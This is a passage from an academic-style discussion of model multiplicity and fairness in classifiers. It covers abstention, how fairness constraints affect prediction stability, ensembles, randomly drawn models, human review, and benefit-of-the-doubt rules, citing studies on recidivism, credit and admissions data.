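*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) likewise found that abstaining can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. Abstaining worked better for models that were already equally accurate for every group.

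Abstaining also leaves some people without a decision. As Meyer and colleagues note, making no decision on a loan application is in effect a refusal. Cooper and colleagues argue that abstaining more often for one group can be better than giving that group more arbitrary and less accurate predictions. On the Adult dataset, almost 40% of the predictions they withheld would have been wrong. This is a good defence of abstaining if someone else then decides those cases, but not if the applicants never get a decision.

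One way to abstain less is to make each of the 101 voters an ensemble itself. On COMPAS, this cut the abstention rate from about 54% to 11%, but the error rate on the classified cases was 30% to 32%, not far below a single model's.

### Fairness methods can make predictions less stable

Long and colleagues show why a fairness requirement can increase multiplicity, even though it rules out some models. Suppose a college admits everyone above a cutoff on a single score, and one cutoff is the most accurate. If that cutoff violates the fairness requirement, the best permitted cutoffs may be one below it and one above it, equally accurate and equally fair. An applicant who scores between these two then gets in only if the college picks the lower one.

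To test this, Long and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds, then applied existing fairness methods to each. On a dataset of US high-school students, the models mostly agreed before the fairness correction. Afterward, predictions were consistent for about half of the students but close to random for 20%. On Brazilian exam data, the average gap in true and false positive rates between racial groups fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Yet two of the methods made scores much less consistent for half of the people, a change that neither the gap nor accuracy measures. A third method avoided this problem, and its models all agreed on 90% of people.

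Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculate how often each person's prediction would flip among *all* possible sets of predictions whose expected accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Let *p* be the person's probability of a positive outcome given the available information. In a large dataset, the chance that a randomly chosen set of predictions differs from the best one for this person is

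1/(1 + exp(*C* × |2*p* − 1|)),

where *C* depends on the dataset and shrinks as the tolerance grows. If *C* is 10, the chance is 50% for someone with *p* = 0.5, about 12% at 0.6 and 0.03% at 0.9. A group's flip rate therefore depends on how many of its members are close to 0.5. On Adult, the advantaged group had more such people and flipped more often, which fits Cooper and colleagues' finding about men. On German Credit and on a health dataset, the disadvantaged group flipped more often.

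Searching for a fair model can make flip rates much less equal. With a tolerance of 0.4 percentage points on German Credit, random near-optimal predictions differed from the best ones for 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men. Predictions that equalised positive rates between the sexes differed from the best ones for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Women are the smaller group, so changing one woman's prediction moves her group's positive rate more than changing one man's moves his, and the search therefore changes more predictions for women.

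Dai and colleagues describe this as a disparity in who receives arbitrary predictions, but that is debatable because the search makes these changes on purpose. In the group with the lower positive rate, it only changes negative predictions to positive ones. If a positive prediction means a loan, the people whose predictions change benefit. The calculation also includes sets of predictions that no ordinary training method would produce, so predictions from real models may change much less often.

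### Stable but wrong

Models can agree about everyone and still be unfair. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a system that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. The models weighted prisoners' characteristics quite differently, but two chosen at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%.

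This stability does not show that the models are accurate. Similar models trained on the same data were wrong about 35% of people. If the 78 models had the same error rate, the two-class identity implies that disagreement accounts for only 4.5 percentage points of it and shared errors for about 30. When every model wrongly labels someone as high-risk, the label does not depend on an arbitrary choice of model, but it harms that person just as much. Low self-consistency can reveal such arbitrariness, but other kinds of unfairness can exist even when self-consistency is high.

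### Does an ensemble remove the choice?

Averaging more models makes the result depend less on any one of them. Long and colleagues prove that the larger two separately trained ensembles are, the more likely they are to give a person similar scores. In their experiments, averages of 17 models on the school data and 30 on the exam data were as consistent as the models had been before the fairness correction, and they remained fair. The predicted class can still change for anyone whose average score is close to the threshold.

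Meyer and colleagues object that an ensemble often adds little accuracy in predictions about people and conceals disagreement among equally good models. An applicant refused by 51 votes to 50 gets the same letter as one refused unanimously, and is less likely to learn that there was anything to contest. The Reconcile algorithm, which Behzad and colleagues tested, hides the original disagreement in the same way. Publishing the vote count would partly answer this objection. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that developers report multiplicity as routinely as test error. But even a large ensemble depends on choices that all its members share, such as which data to use and what to predict.

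### Drawing a model at random

*On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) proposes openly accepting the arbitrariness and spreading it evenly across people. An institution could keep several classifiers and draw one at random for each person, just as courts often assign cases to judges at random so that everyone has the same chance of a lenient or a strict one.

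Suppose one classifier accepts half of all women and a second accepts the other half. Using either one alone gives half of the women no chance of acceptance, while choosing between them at random gives every woman a 50% chance. If every classifier accepts men and women at equal rates, random choice does too, and the same is true of true positive rates. However, even if the share of accepted people who are true positives is the same for men and women under each classifier, it may differ under random choice, because each classifier accepts a different set of people.

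Drawing a classifier at random can be fair even when the individual classifiers are not. In one of their examples, the first classifier accepts two thirds of women and no men, and the second accepts one third of men and no women. Drawing the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3 accepts 2/9 of each sex.

Drawing one model at random gives an expected error equal to the average error of the models, so it loses any gain from averaging or voting. This is a strong reason not to use it for diagnosing skin lesions. A random draw is easier to justify when there are more suitable people than places, and when many institutions would otherwise use the same model. Suppose half of all equally good models would accept a certain job applicant. If three employers share one randomly chosen model, the applicant has a 50% chance of being rejected by all three. If each employer draws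 its own model independently, the chance is 12.5%. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues for some randomness on similar grounds.

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) summarises two objections to randomising decisions, that it wastes information and that it can harm one group without helping another. These objections apply most clearly when a system randomises decisions about the better-served group just to equalise error rates. But choosing at random among equally accurate models is, on average, as accurate as using any one of them.

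A more practical difficulty is that people dislike randomising. In Meyer and colleagues' survey, it was the least popular way to settle disagreements between models. Ignoring the disagreements was also unpopular, and respondents preferred to let a human expert decide.

### Sending disputed cases to people

Human review can work well when models disagree about something that people find obvious, as in some of Gomez and colleagues' toxic-comment examples. But it helps only if reviewers don't simply follow whichever model's output they see. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two similarly accurate models scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and their scores differed for 73.2% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

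Seeing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points. The effect was not statistically significant overall or in any demographic group examined. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, and only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect that would matter to them.

Human judgment can also introduce unfairness. Lee and colleagues describe two earlier studies with opposite results. In a Pennsylvania county, reports about Black and white children led to further action at different rates, and child-welfare staff who could overrule an algorithm reduced that gap from 20% to 9%. In Kentucky, judges overrode the recommended bail terms more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

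### Giving people the benefit of the doubt

Singh and Castillo instead resolve disagreements in the prisoner's favour by using the lowest of the models' risk scores. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with typical single models, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as high-risk from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. The average accuracy for the two classes was 70.6%, slightly higher than with a vote or a random draw.

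Part of this success may be specific to the data. The training data included recent prisoners who had reoffended but not those who hadn't, because confirming that someone has not reoffended takes five years. This probably made the models overestimate risk, and choosing the lowest score helps correct this.

The decision also affects which answer gives someone the benefit of the doubt. For a skin lesion, the lowest risk score could leave a melanoma untreated, so a cautious rule would refer the patient if *any* model suspects cancer. If a university with a fixed number of places uses each applicant's most favourable score, it must raise the admission threshold for everyone.
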